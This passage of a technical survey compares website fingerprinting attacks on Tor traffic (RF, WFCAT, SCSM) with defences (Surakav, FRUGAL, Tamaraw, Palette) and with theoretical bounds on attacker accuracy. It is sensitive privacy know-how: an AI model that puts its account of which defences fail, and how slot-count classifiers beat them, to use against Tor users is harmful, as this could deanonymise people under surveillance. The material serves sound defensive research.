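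TrapFlow's data overhead in the live test is 103.5% in the table of results but 63.4% in the text. The table is more likely to be correct, because further live tests at three connection speeds all gave figures between 101% and 105%. That would put TrapFlow about level with FRONT, which had an overhead of 105.4%.

Liang and colleagues want the exit relay to insert TrapFlow's trigger, because only the exit can see which site the user is visiting. Dummy traffic from the exit would take up capacity on all three relays, including the scarce exits. Once TrapFlow marks every page, it no longer needs to know the destination, so a middle relay could insert the trigger instead. The prototype runs on a bridge, which shows that the exit is not essential.

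### Perturbations meant to survive retraining

Other teams kept the older idea of crafted perturbations but changed what they optimise. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Resisting DNN-Based Website Fingerprinting Attacks Enhanced by Adversarial Training*, designed their defence to beat a retrained attacker. The same group followed with *Trace-agnostic and Adversarial Training-resilient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2024). The two goals in its title are in tension. A trace-agnostic perturbation, like a blind one, does not depend on the particular page load, so a retrained attacker can easily learn it unless it changes between visits.

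FRUGAL, the defence in *Cease at the Ultimate Goodness* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), is designed to reduce the mutual information between a trace and its site instead of trying to fool classifiers. Mutual information is how much an eavesdropper's uncertainty about the site falls after seeing the traffic. With 95 equally likely sites, the uncertainty starts at about 6.6 bits. If the traffic narrows the choice to two equally likely sites, one bit remains and the mutual information is about 5.6 bits. Padding that left all 95 sites equally likely would reduce the mutual information to zero, and no classifier could then beat a random guess.

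Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for real traffic, so FRUGAL trains a neural network to estimate an upper bound on it. A second network learns by trial and error where to put dummies. It takes a trace, inserts a small batch, and gets a reward based on how much the estimate fell. It repeats this on the altered trace for a fixed number of rounds, which sets the overhead in advance. The estimator has to keep learning too, because each batch of dummies makes the traffic less like the original.

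On the Deep Fingerprinting recordings, FRUGAL kept most of its protection when the attacker retrained. At 80% overhead, the Deep Fingerprinting attack identified 9.42% of loads after retraining on defended traffic, and RF identified 18.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested Palette, a 2024 defence that gives each group of pages a shared pattern. At 87% overhead, the same two attacks identified 20.27% and 46.43% of loads. FRUGAL's headline figure of 2.68% for Deep Fingerprinting, at 30% overhead, is for an attacker who had not retrained.

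DeTorrent, which also only adds dummies, let a retrained Deep Fingerprinting identify 74.5% of loads on the same collection of home pages at a similar overhead. Much of the gap between 74.5% and 9.42% probably arises because FRUGAL in its full form has the whole trace before it places any dummies, as Mockingbird did, which is impossible on a live connection. A version for live use decides after each stretch of traffic how many dummies to add, if any. In simulation, it held Deep Fingerprinting to 4.69% and RF to 14.1% at 30% overhead, close to the full version's results before retraining.

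Even the live version needs information about which website the user is visiting. The user's browser has this information, but the relay that adds the incoming dummies does not, and giving it to a relay next to the user would reveal what the defence is meant to hide. The user's computer would instead have to send the middle relay a padding plan that does not name the site, and work out that plan from traffic it receives only after the relay has sent it on.

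## Attacks that read coarse timing, and the breaking of Surakav, 2023 to 2026

Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok read a trace one cell at a time, and most defences up to 2022 had been shown to work against classifiers of that kind. From 2023, attackers began to summarise the traffic first by counting the cells in short time slots. This removed most of the protection that padding-only defences still gave. Surakav was more resistant, but in a December 2024 test the classifier WFCAT identified 59% of page loads defended by Surakav, while Deep Fingerprinting identified 12%.

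### RF: counting cells in slots of 44 milliseconds

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, built the RF (Robust Fingerprinting) attack after measuring which features of a trace stay informative under a defence. They took 100 loads of each of 95 home pages, undefended and defended by WTF-PAD, FRONT and Walkie-Talkie, and estimated how many bits of information each feature revealed about the site. The defences greatly changed what an attacker could learn from statistics about the whole trace or from the sequence of cells. But the number of packets in each second revealed almost as much under WTF-PAD and FRONT as with no defence.

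RF therefore replaces the trace with a table of counts, the traffic aggregation matrix. It has one row for each direction and one column for every 44 milliseconds:

m(d, j) = the number of cells in direction d that pass between (j − 1) × 44 ms and j × 44 ms.

The matrix covers the first 80 seconds of a load in about 1,800 columns. The twelve-cell trace from earlier lasts just under a second and has cells in only five of them.

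| Slot | 1 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at | 0 ms | 308 ms | 572 ms | 616 ms | 924 ms |
| Outgoing cells | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming cells | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a defence adds one incoming dummy at 0.2 seconds and another at 0.605 seconds. In the row of signs that Deep Fingerprinting uses, the first dummy pushes ten later cells along by one place, and the last four cells end up two places from where they started. In the matrix, only two slots change, with slot 5 going from 0 to 1 and slot 14 from 4 to 5.

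Random dummies also tend to average out over several slots, as Random-WT's did over a whole page load. Suppose a defence adds about 4 dummies to each slot, give or take 2, and two pages differ by 2 real cells per slot. Over 25 slots, or 1.1 seconds, the pages differ by 50 cells, while the noise in the total is about 10. A convolutional network combines neighbouring slots, so it can detect such differences.

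RF is less robust to delays than to padding, because a cell that waits long enough moves into another slot. Shen and colleagues measured how far each of three traffic representations shifted between undefended and defended traces of the same sites. RF's matrix hardly shifted as padding increased. It did shift as delays increased, but it remained the most stable of the three until the delays reached about 15% of the loading time.

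They tried slots from 22 to 352 milliseconds. Very short slots are mostly empty, and very long ones obscure how the page load progresses. An ordinary convolutional network classifies the matrix.

### What RF did to the older defences

Shen and colleagues tested RF on the Deep Fingerprinting recordings and retrained every attacker on defended traffic. They simulated all the defences except Walkie-Talkie, for which they used Rahman and colleagues' recordings from the live Tor network.

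| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok | RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 63% | 0% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| FRONT | 103% | 0% | 76.9% | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 93.9% |
| TrafficSliver (best scheme, one guard) | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 57.6% | 79.7% |
| RegulaTor | 77% | 5% | 21.0% | 47.1% | 67.4% |
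| Tamaraw | 105% | 43% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

FRONT doubled the traffic, but RF's accuracy stayed within six percentage points of its accuracy on undefended traces. Walkie-Talkie, which was meant to cap any attacker's accuracy at 50%, protected no better. RegulaTor delays cells as well as adding dummies. It sends incoming traffic at a high rate that gradually decays, and returns to the high rate whenever too many real cells are waiting. This gave more protection than padding alone, though RF still identified two in three page loads.

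Shen and colleagues also tested a defence aimed at the matrix. It adds dummy packets until the number of packets in each slot is a power of two, so that counts of 5, 6 and 7 all become 8. This increased the data sent by 45% and barely affected RF, which still identified 98.6% of the loads. Rounding hides the exact count, but a slot with 70 packets still looks very different from one with 5.

Shen and colleagues did better with a defence that delays cells. It finds the stretches of traffic that matter most to RF's classifier, then makes a page imitate such stretches from another site, slot by slot. If the number of waiting cells is between 0.8 and 1.3 times the target, it sends them as they are, much as Surakav's regulator does. RF identified 52.6% of the loads, at a data overhead of 73% and a time overhead of 14%. They call this defence preliminary because they did not test an attack adapted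 to it, and they describe better protection without delays as an open problem.

### WFCAT: adding the gaps between cells

RF's matrix discards everything that happens inside a slot. Forty cells spread evenly over 44 milliseconds and forty cells in a single clump produce the same count. Jiajun Gong, the first author of the 2022 Surakav paper, led the team that built WFCAT to recover this information. Gong and colleagues start from the gap before each cell:

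δᵢ = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁,

where tᵢ is the time of cell i and the first cell has a gap of zero. They then sort the cells in each slot by the size of their gaps:

h(r, d, k) = the number of cells in slot k and direction d whose gap falls in bin r.

WFCAT keeps RF's 44-millisecond slots and uses nine bins, so each page load becomes 9 × 2 × 1,800 = 32,400 numbers. The bins widen logarithmically because most gaps are very short. A slow Tor circuit also tends to multiply gaps rather than add a fixed amount, and a logarithmic scale turns that multiplication into a roughly constant shift.

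With only three bins, the twelve-cell trace gives this histogram.

| Slot | Direction | Gap under 10 ms | 10 to under 100 ms | 100 ms or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outgoing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Outgoing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Incoming | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | Incoming | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | Outgoing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | Incoming | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to RF's count, such as 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for slot 14. The histogram also shows that two of those four cells arrived immediately after another cell and one arrived after a long gap.

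WFCAT's network is convolutional too, but its first layer is more elaborate. The layer's templates cover both directions at once and span one, three, five or seven slots, the longest of which covers about 0.3 seconds. A small side network then gives each set of scores a weight between 0 and 1, to reduce the influence of uninformative ones. More convolutional layers follow, and the last step averages over the whole page load to produce one score per site. Training took about seven minutes on a data-centre graphics card, compared with nearly 15 for RF.

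### The closed-world test on 100 sites

Gong and colleagues recorded 100 loads of each of 100 popular pages on the live Tor network, with the user's machine in Singapore and the entry relay in America. They ran Surakav live, using its own software, and simulated the other defences on the undefended recordings. All the attackers trained on defended traffic.

| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok | RF | WFCAT |
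|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| WTF-PAD | 23% | 0% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| FRONT | 76% | 0% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| Surakav | 103% | 23% | 12.3% | 15.0% | 30.9% | 59.1% |
| TrafficSliver | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 14.7% | 39.9% | 50.1% |
| RegulaTor | 45% | 23% | 13.0% | 24.7% | 38.5% | 47.8% |
| Palette | 131% | 6% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
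| Tamaraw | 173% | 34% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 8.0% |

WFCAT's accuracy against FRONT was barely a point below its accuracy against no defence. Against Surakav it was 28 points more accurate than RF and 44 points more accurate than Tik-Tok. (The paper's abstract gives the lead over Tik-Tok as 48 points, which does not match its own results.)

A weak configuration does not explain the result, since Surakav's data overhead was 103% here, against 81% for the heavy setting in the 2022 open-world test. The older attacks also did as badly as expected against a strict setting. Tik-Tok identified 15% of the loads, close to its 13% in 2022 with Surakav's tolerance tightened to 0.2. Surakav would still have looked like a strong defence if tested only against Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok.

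The ranking of the defences is less certain than that of the attacks. WFCAT did worse against RegulaTor than against Surakav, although RegulaTor added less than half as much data. But RegulaTor's delays were simulated, and simulations have often been inaccurate for defences that delay real cells.

WFCAT partially broke Surakav in the open-world test, which used 10,000 loads of monitored pages and 10,000 of unmonitored pages. It had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.44, compared with 0.20 and 0.25 for RF. For every 100 monitored visits, WFCAT made 44 correct identifications and about 35 wrong ones. With ten unmonitored visits per monitored one instead of one, its precision would be between 0.11 and 0.56, depending on how many of the wrong identifications came from unmonitored pages.

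### How much the gaps contributed

Gong and colleagues also swapped the parts of the two attacks to find out where the improvement came from. The table shows accuracy against Surakav.

| Input | RF's network | WFCAT's network |
|---|---|---|
| Counts per slot | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| Gap histogram | 36.3% | 59.1% |

Changing the network added 19 to 23 percentage points, compared with 5 to 9 for changing the input. WFCAT's network identified half of the loads from plain counts, without any information about the gaps. It scored about the same with two bins, at 49%, and reached 58% with four.

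WFCAT mainly exploits the number of cells in each slot of Surakav's traffic, which was already in RF's matrix. The gaps also help, but a defence that disguised only the gaps would still leave the attacker with about 50%.

### Why Surakav leaks despite its random clock

Surakav's designers had expected timing to reveal little, but Gong and colleagues now describe Surakav's padding as time-sensitive. They say that strong defences delay or pad cells at moments that depend on what the page is doing, and that a classifier can learn that timing.

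The two claims are compatible, because the random clock controls when a burst leaves and the waiting data influences how large it is. Tik-Tok adds the cells' times to Deep Fingerprinting. This improved the attack by less than three percentage points against Surakav, but by almost twelve against RegulaTor, which changes its sending rate when real cells pile up. Surakav's clock therefore seems to hide exact times fairly well.

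Burst sizes are a different matter. Surakav's rounds start about 42 milliseconds apart on average, so one of RF's slots holds about one round.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.4 and the reference bursts average 50 incoming cells. While a large image is loading, real cells are always waiting, so the proxy sends the most it can, about 70 cells per round. While the page is idle, it sends 30 per round or skips the reply. An observer learns little from a single burst, but over a second, about 24 rounds add up to roughly 1,680 cells while the image loads and at most 720 while the page is idle. If the reference bursts varied independently, with a standard deviation as large as their average, the standard deviation of the totals would be only about 20% of their average, so the two cases would still be easy to tell apart.

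In practice, the reference bursts do not vary independently, because they all imitate one page load. That page load has its own busy and idle stretches, which can hide or mimic the real ones. This is probably part of why WFCAT reaches only 59%.

Earlier experiments fit the explanation. In the 2022 tests, attacks did much better when the proxy skipped nearly all its empty replies. Tamaraw, whose sending rate never depends on the page, held WFCAT to 8%.

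Witwer rebuilt RegulaTor in Maybenot, a framework that does not give a defence access to the number of cells waiting. His version therefore returned to the high sending rate at random moments instead of when the queue grew. Tik-Tok identified 22.0% of loads under a simulation of the original at its lighter setting, and 9.9% under the random version. Witwer attributes the drop partly to the random restarts, which no longer leak the length of the queue. But his version also had no limit on padding, and its data overhead was 178%, compared with 70% for the original, so the restarts cannot explain the whole drop.

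It is unclear how much each mechanism contributes in Surakav. The 2024 ablation varied the attack but not the defence, so it cannot separate the effect of the tolerance from that of the skipped replies or the length of the load, which Surakav does little to hide. Running WFCAT against Surakav with zero tolerance and no skipping would help settle this, though that version would need more than the 120% extra data that Surakav needed at zero tolerance with skipping on.

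Gong and colleagues suggest combining defences, for example by splitting traffic over several paths and disguising each part with Surakav or FRONT. The 2022 study had already combined Surakav with TrafficSliver, with very good results, but it tested the pair only against Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok. WFCAT has since outperformed both attacks by wide margins against each defence separately.

### Slow circuits and short supplies of recordings

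A fixed slot of 44 milliseconds makes an attack sensitive to connection speed. If a fast circuit delivers 90 cells in one slot, a circuit a third as fast delivers 30 in each of three slots, so the same page produces a different pattern.

Gong and colleagues trained the attacks on the fastest 80% of each page's loads and tested them on the slowest 10%, then did the reverse.

| Attack on Surakav | Training and test loads of mixed speeds | Trained on slow, tested on fast | Trained on fast, tested on slow |
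|---|---|---|---|
| RF | 30.9% | 32.1% | 15.8% |
| WFCAT | 59.1% | 48.0% | 32.1% |

WFCAT lost nearly half of its accuracy when trained on fast page loads and tested on slow ones. Even against FRONT, it fell from 93.2% to 59.4%. Gong and colleagues think slow loads are harder because pages arrive incomplete and lost packets must be resent. An attacker can reduce the problem by recording over many circuits of different speeds, as the main test in effect did. The 32% and 48% apply to an attacker who did not, and an eavesdropper on a real victim will usually fall between these two cases.

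The number of recordings also matters. With only 20 training loads per site, WFCAT reached about 37% on Surakav, about six points above RF's best result. The full training set raised that to 59%. The attacker had at most 100 loads of each page, so one with more recordings might do better still.

Collecting these loads is the slow part. The undefended and Surakav recordings took a month in all, partly because the team ran no more than five clients at once to avoid straining the Tor network. Attackers can easily generate extra FRONT traces from old recordings, but they cannot do this for Surakav because simulations of it are inaccurate.

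### Attacks that need less, 2026

Some of the newest work tries to reduce the resources needed to attack defended traffic. *Local Order Matters* (November 2026) presents a convolutional network small enough to train without a graphics card, and evaluates it in a closed world on FRONT. *SCSM* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) aims to reduce the effort of recording traffic. It presents a foundation model, a network that first learns from a large body of unlabelled data and then adapts to a particular task with a few labelled examples.

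Its input is similar to RF's matrix. For each slot, it records the number of outgoing cells, the number of incoming cells, the number of slots since the last one with any traffic, and the number of clusters the cells form. With 44-millisecond slots, slot 8 of the twelve-cell trace becomes 1, 3, 7 and 3. The last number is 3 because the cells at 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 seconds are far enough apart to count as separate clusters. SCSM then takes logarithms so that very busy slots do not dominate.

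Pretraining needs no knowledge of which site produced a trace.

1. The program takes a random group of two to five recorded page loads.
2. It cuts each load in two, shuffles the parts, takes a fragment from each load and lays the fragments end to end, overlapping or with gaps between them.
3. It picks a slot length between 5 and 50 milliseconds, converts the result into a matrix and blanks out half of the columns.
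4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the same group with new random choices.
5. The network learns to give the two versions similar outputs, and to give versions made from different groups dissimilar ones.

Training with random slot lengths prepares the network for connections of different speeds, which WFCAT handled badly. For a new task, the attacker adds a final layer and trains on ten labelled loads of each site. To classify a trace, the model scores it at five slot lengths and averages the scores.

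Deng and colleagues tested this on the Deep Fingerprinting recordings, after pretraining on undefended traffic from other sources. They assumed the attacker knows the defence and can record ten defended loads per site. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each site and averages the results over the sites.

| Defence | Deep Fingerprinting | RF | SCSM |
|---|---|---|---|
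| None | 82.0% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 50.6% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| FRONT | 23.9% | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| RegulaTor | 7.7% | 30.1% | 27.0% |
| Palette | 8.1% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Tamaraw | 6.9% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Average of eight defended tests | 20.9% | 40.4% | 42.5% |

SCSM's lead over RF shrinks from seven points on undefended traffic to about two on defended traffic, an average that includes three versions of TrafficSliver. RF is ahead on FRONT and RegulaTor. Pretraining on undefended page loads evidently teaches the network little about defended ones. Perhaps pretraining on defended traffic would help more, but Deng and colleagues did not try it.

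RF's column is the more worrying one for defenders. With ten recordings per site, 950 in total, this 2023 attack reached 62.5% against FRONT. An attacker who needs so few recordings can feasibly collect new ones and retrain whenever the pages or the defence change. The test did not include the Surakav defence or the WFCAT attack.

Counting by slots also works when a user opens several pages at once. *PrismWF* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used six numbers per slot, covering both volume and gaps, on recordings in which two pages started loading 3 to 10 seconds apart. On average, 89.1% of the attack's top two guesses were right with no defence. Simulated FRONT lowered this to 87.0%, WTF-PAD to 85.0% and RegulaTor to 71.6%. FRONT and WTF-PAD, which only add padding, gave little protection even though each page adds noise to the other.

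Palette, one of the defences that WFCAT could not break, may be vulnerable to a newer attack. Lantern's *Website fingerprinting*, a collection of research paper summaries, describes a 2026 attack based on an autoencoder, a network that here learns how a defence transforms each page's traffic. By that account, the attack scored above 80% against Palette, where WFCAT had reached 16%. The figures come from different recordings and the higher one is second-hand, so the comparison is rough. The attack relies on the defence disguising each page in a consistent way. Surakav draws a new pattern for every load, so the attack would probably be less effective against it than WFCAT already is.

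## What can be proved, and what a learned defence leaves unproved

On the same recordings of traffic defended by Surakav, Tik-Tok identified 15% of page loads and WFCAT identified 59%. The 15% result showed only how well Tik-Tok performed, and set no limit on what a later classifier could do. Cai and colleagues raised this objection to the whole field in 2014 and proposed scoring defences against an ideal attacker instead of existing attacks.

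### The best possible classifier

Suppose the user visits one of two pages, A and B, equally often. Let P(t) be the probability that page A produces the defended trace t, and Q(t) the same for page B. The ideal attacker knows both and names whichever page is likelier to produce the trace, so its accuracy is

½ × Σₜ max( P(t), Q(t) ).

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. P and Q each add up to 1, so the accuracy simplifies to

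½ × (1 + TV), where TV = ½ × Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|.

TV is the total variation distance between the two pages' traffic. It is 0 if both pages produce the same traces equally often and 1 if they never produce the same trace. In the earlier example with 0 to 200 random dummies, half of the loads fell where the pages overlapped, so TV was ½ and the best possible accuracy was 75%. The ideal attacker's error rate, here 25%, is called the Bayes error.

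A real classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). Accuracy of 55% proves that TV is at least 0.1, but it could still be as high as 1. Proving that a defence works requires an upper bound on TV.

With many pages, the ideal attacker combines each page's popularity with the chance that it produces the observed trace. Nobody can calculate this attacker's error directly for real traffic, because almost every recorded trace is unique and a lookup table would treat them all as perfectly recognisable. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, ran into this problem when he applied Cai and colleagues' method to recordings defended by Tamaraw. With exact packet times included, the method put the ideal attacker's error at 11%. With only the two packet counts that Tamaraw is supposed to reveal, it gave 91%, which cannot be the minimum error because a simple existing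 attack had an error of 86.6%. Cherubin suspects noise in the data.

### Estimating the limit from features

Cherubin's own method starts from a list of features, such as the number of incoming packets, and estimates the Bayes error of any classifier that uses only those. It relies on the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new trace the label of the most similar recorded one. With unlimited recordings, the nearest neighbour has practically the same features as the new trace, so its label is like a second random draw from the pages that produce such traffic. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that this rule's error is at most about twice the Bayes error. Turned round, their result for n equally likely pages is

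Bayes error ≥ (n − 1)/n × ( 1 − √( 1 − n/(n − 1) × E ) ),

where E is the nearest-neighbour error. If the rule mislabels half the traces of 100 pages, the Bayes error is at least 29%, and no classifier using those features can exceed 71% accuracy.

The method treats the defence as a black box, so it works for both random and fixed defences. But discarding information can only raise the Bayes error, so a limit estimated from a list of features does not apply to an attacker who reads the whole trace. Cherubin tried to estimate the limit from whole traces and got worse results, because the rule needs far more recordings when each trace is a long row of numbers. The guarantee also holds only for unlimited data, and no theorem gives a sufficient number of recordings.

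Cherubin noticed that the best features of 2016 were barely better than those of 2014 and took this as a sign that improvement was getting harder. Deep Fingerprinting, which finds its own features, appeared a year later. *DeepSE-WF* (Veicht, Renggli and Barradas, 2022) therefore applied the nearest-neighbour estimate to features that such networks had learned, with up to 4,500 loads of each of 100 sites. The table compares its lowest estimates with Cherubin's, which came from 90 loads of each of 100 pages. The two studies used different recordings and some different settings.

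| Defence | Estimated minimum error, hand-picked features | Estimated minimum error, learned features | Lowest error of a real attack on the larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| WTF-PAD | 48.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| FRONT (lighter setting) | not tested | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Tamaraw | 69.0% | 85.4% | 93.2% |

The limit for WTF-PAD had fallen almost to zero. Veicht and colleagues also found that the estimates for WTF-PAD and FRONT kept falling as they added recordings, while Tamaraw's hardly moved. A falling estimate is a useful warning sign, since more data or a better network would probably lower it further. But they treat the formula's result as an estimate of the Bayes error and not as a guaranteed lower limit, because with limited data it can be too high. The choice of network also still matters. For FRONT, the minimum error estimated from Var-CNN's features was less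 than half that from Deep Fingerprinting's. They did not test Surakav.

### Counting leaks in bits

Another approach measures mutual information, the quantity that FRUGAL is trained to reduce, for one feature at a time. For the site W and a feature F it is

I(W; F) = H(W) − H(W | F),

where H(W) and H(W | F) are the uncertainty before and after seeing the feature. With 100 equally likely sites, H(W) is about 6.64 bits, and a feature that sorts the sites into four equal groups leaks 2 bits.

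*Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) introduced a tool called WeFDE. It estimates how each feature's values are distributed for each site, draws samples from those distributions and averages their leakage. Gong and colleagues used WeFDE in 2022 to compare Surakav with other defences. They measured 3,043 features, removed those that repeated others, and kept the 100 that leaked most.

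| Defence | Largest leak from one feature | Median leak among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 bits | not stated |
| FRONT | 1.83 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Tamaraw | 1.78 bits | 1.41 bits |
| Surakav-light | 1.65 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Surakav-heavy | 1.59 bits | 1.09 bits |

They concluded that Surakav leaked the least, and took Tamaraw's higher median as further evidence that Surakav-heavy was stronger. Later attacks reversed this ranking. WFCAT identified 59% of loads under Surakav and 8% under Tamaraw. *Lightening the Load* lists the strongest published results as 81.5% for Surakav and 25.3% for Tamaraw, both from LASERBEAK. This 2024 attack feeds several timing and burst features to a network with attention layers.

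In the undefended row, no single feature leaked more than 2.85 bits, enough to sort the sites into about seven equal groups. Deep Fingerprinting still identified 96% of monitored visits by combining many features. The measurements could not settle the matter because they covered each feature separately, not how much the features reveal together.

This probably explains the reversal. Under Tamaraw, almost everything an eavesdropper can measure follows from two rounded packet counts, so features such as total size and loading time give largely the same information. Under Surakav each feature reveals a little less, but hundreds of bursts each depend on the data waiting at that moment, and their small leaks add up. WeFDE can also estimate the combined leak, but Veicht and colleagues found that its estimate was close to the 6.64-bit maximum whether or not a defence was running. For CS-BuFLO, a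 relative of Tamaraw, their own method gave 2.46 bits.

In *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, no hand-picked feature leaked more than 1.7 bits under Dolos, the lowest maximum of the defences compared. This is consistent with Dolos's good results against retrained attackers, but like Surakav's 1.59 bits, it does not guarantee protection.

### Watching for a single page

All the figures so far are for an attacker trying to identify which of many pages the user is visiting. In *The One-Page Setting* (2021), Tao Wang argued that this setting makes defences look too good, and proposed an attacker who tries only to determine whether the user is visiting one particular page.

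In an invented example, a defence makes the target page and four others look identical, while the remaining 95 of 100 pages look different from these five. An attacker who has to name the page behind one of the five will be right 20% of the time. An attacker who cares only about the target can flag all five, which catches every visit to the target and wrongly flags 4 of the other 99 pages, or about 4%. Against this second attacker, the same defence offers little more than a modest false positive rate.

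Tamaraw performed much as the example suggests. In the usual test, Wang's attacker had a true positive rate of 2.9%. In the one-page setting, the rate rose to 37% with 4.4% false positives, or 91% with 21% false positives. To fix this, Wang added more random padding to Tamaraw so that pages spread more evenly over the groups.

Gong and colleagues repeated the test on their live recordings, using k-fingerprinting as the attack and each of the 100 monitored pages in turn as the target. The last column gives precision, calculated with the formula from the first section and assuming ten visits to other pages for every visit to the target.

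| Defence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 1.5% | 87% |
| FRONT | 85.2% | 14.4% | 37% |
| Tamaraw | 87.1% | 13.2% | 40% |
| Surakav-light | 86.1% | 12.9% | 40% |
| Surakav-heavy | 82.8% | 19.4% | 30% |

Under each of these defences, k-fingerprinting detected more than 80% of monitored visits here, compared with fewer than 1% in the main open-world test. The defences still help, since most alarms would be false at r = 10 and nearly all at r = 1,000. But r is much lower for an attacker who already suspects someone of visiting a particular page, and people under such suspicion are the ones a defence most needs to protect.

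Surakav-heavy did best, but not by a clear margin, because the rates varied by about 5 to 7 percentage points between target pages, as much as the gap between the defences. K-fingerprinting is also an old attack that did badly against Surakav elsewhere, and Gong and colleagues did not run a deep-network attack in this setting.

### Anonymity sets

Defences with guarantees all make several pages produce exactly the same traffic, so an eavesdropper cannot tell them apart. Such a group of pages is called an anonymity set. *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014) showed how to build these sets with supersequences. A supersequence is a sequence of cells that contains every member's real cells in the right order. If one page needs the directions + − − + and another needs + − + −, both can load inside + − − + −, with one dummy cell each.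 The defence sends this supersequence whichever of the two pages the user visits.

The proof requires a deterministic defence, which always turns the same input trace into the same output. Random noise may not hide the differences between pages, and an attacker who can link several loads of the same page can average out some of the noise.

Cai and colleagues worked out the least data that any defence, random or not, must add to reach a given level of protection. They consider an attacker who sees only the total size of each page load. To hold this attacker to an average accuracy of ε over n pages, a defence must produce at most ε × n distinct sizes. The method that adds the least data is to sort the pages by size, divide the list into groups and pad each page to the size of the largest in its group.

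Suppose four pages have 100, 200, 900 and 1,000 cells. Splitting them into two groups and padding each page to the size of the largest in its group caps an attacker's accuracy at 50%. The split with the least overhead sends 200, 200, 1,000 and 1,000 cells, which adds 9%. Putting all four pages in one group lowers the cap to 25% but adds 82%. This minimum overhead applies to learned defences too. For 800 sites, a Tamaraw setting that capped accuracy at 3.4% had 31 times the minimum overhead. The minimum assumes that the defender knows every page's size beforehand, so a defence for ordinary browsing cannot be expected to get close to it.

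These caps are averages. If 100 pages fall into ten groups, the average cap is 10%, even if nine of the groups each contain a single page that the attacker recognises every time. Cai and colleagues also define a stricter guarantee that protects every page equally, but like most of the field, they report the average.

### Adaptive Tamaraw

Most of Tamaraw's overhead comes from sending very different pages at the same rate. Adaptive Tamaraw, proposed in *Lightening the Load*, starts every page load at a common rate, then switches to a lower-overhead rate shared by similar pages.

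1. Before deployment, the designers sort the recorded loads of each page into at most six recurring patterns, because adverts and changing content can make one page load in several ways.
2. They group similar patterns from different pages into anonymity sets of at least k patterns, and choose lighter sending rates for each set.
3. During a load, a neural network and a set of decision trees guess which set the traffic belongs to. The software may switch to a set's rates only at one fixed time for that set, so the moment of switching reveals the set and nothing more.

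The defence still follows Tamaraw's rule of continuing until the packet count reaches a multiple of L. Loads in the same set can then differ only in their final length, so the attacker's best strategy is to guess the most common page among loads of the observed length. Suppose 60 of a set's 100 loads end at one length, where the most common page accounts for 30, and 40 end at another, where the most common page accounts for 10. The attacker is right for 30 + 10 = 40 of the 100 loads. By the theorem, the attacker's average success cannot exceed the average of this best success rate over all the sets.

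With k = 2 and L = 100, the cap on accuracy was about 75%. With k = 30 and L = 1,000, it fell below 17%, at an average overhead of 248% in data and 150% in time. The designers recommend k = 7 and L = 100, which capped accuracy at 45%. At one typical rate, this setting lowered Tamaraw's data overhead from 106% to 95% and its time overhead from 53% to 47%. The saving of 99 percentage points in the abstract is the data and time savings added together for k = 2, where the protection is weaker.

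RF, the strongest of four real attacks, came close to the cap, identifying 33% to 40% of loads at four settings with caps between 35% and 43%. The other three attacks, including LASERBEAK, did worse. For pages outside the training set, the cap was lower, at 31%, but Adaptive Tamaraw saved almost no data. With time overhead held below 10%, it needed 277% extra data, against 279% for ordinary Tamaraw.

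The inequality is proved, but the 45% is a measurement, because the mix of pages in each set comes from recordings. Someone who visits a different mix of pages would have a different cap. The calculation for familiar pages also assumes that each page gets its intended set, whereas the live software chose the right set for 81% of loads, a wrong one for 9% and none for 10%. The designers expect these mistakes to confuse attackers, but they could help an attacker if a page often lands in a set where it stands out. An attacker who inferred the set from the moment of switching stayed below the cap at all 33 sending rates tested, which is some reassurance.

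### Palette's clusters

Palette, from 2024, also groups pages, but follows a pattern closer to real traffic than a constant rate is. It counts the cells in each time slot for every recorded load of a page and keeps the highest count for each slot. Starting from one page, it adds the page with the closest counts until the group has at least k members. It then shapes every load of those pages towards the group's common pattern.

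If every load followed the pattern exactly, an attacker could do no better than guess among the members. There is no proof that loads under Palette do, and *Lightening the Load* describes Palette as close to a formal guarantee but without one. The evidence is therefore experimental, and the results vary. The best attack on Palette in the WFCAT study reached 16.5%, while RF reached 32% in *Red Pill and Blue Pill* (2024), the paper behind TrapFlow, and 46% in the FRUGAL tests. Palette also has no pattern for a page that it has never recorded.

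### Could a generated pattern carry a bound?

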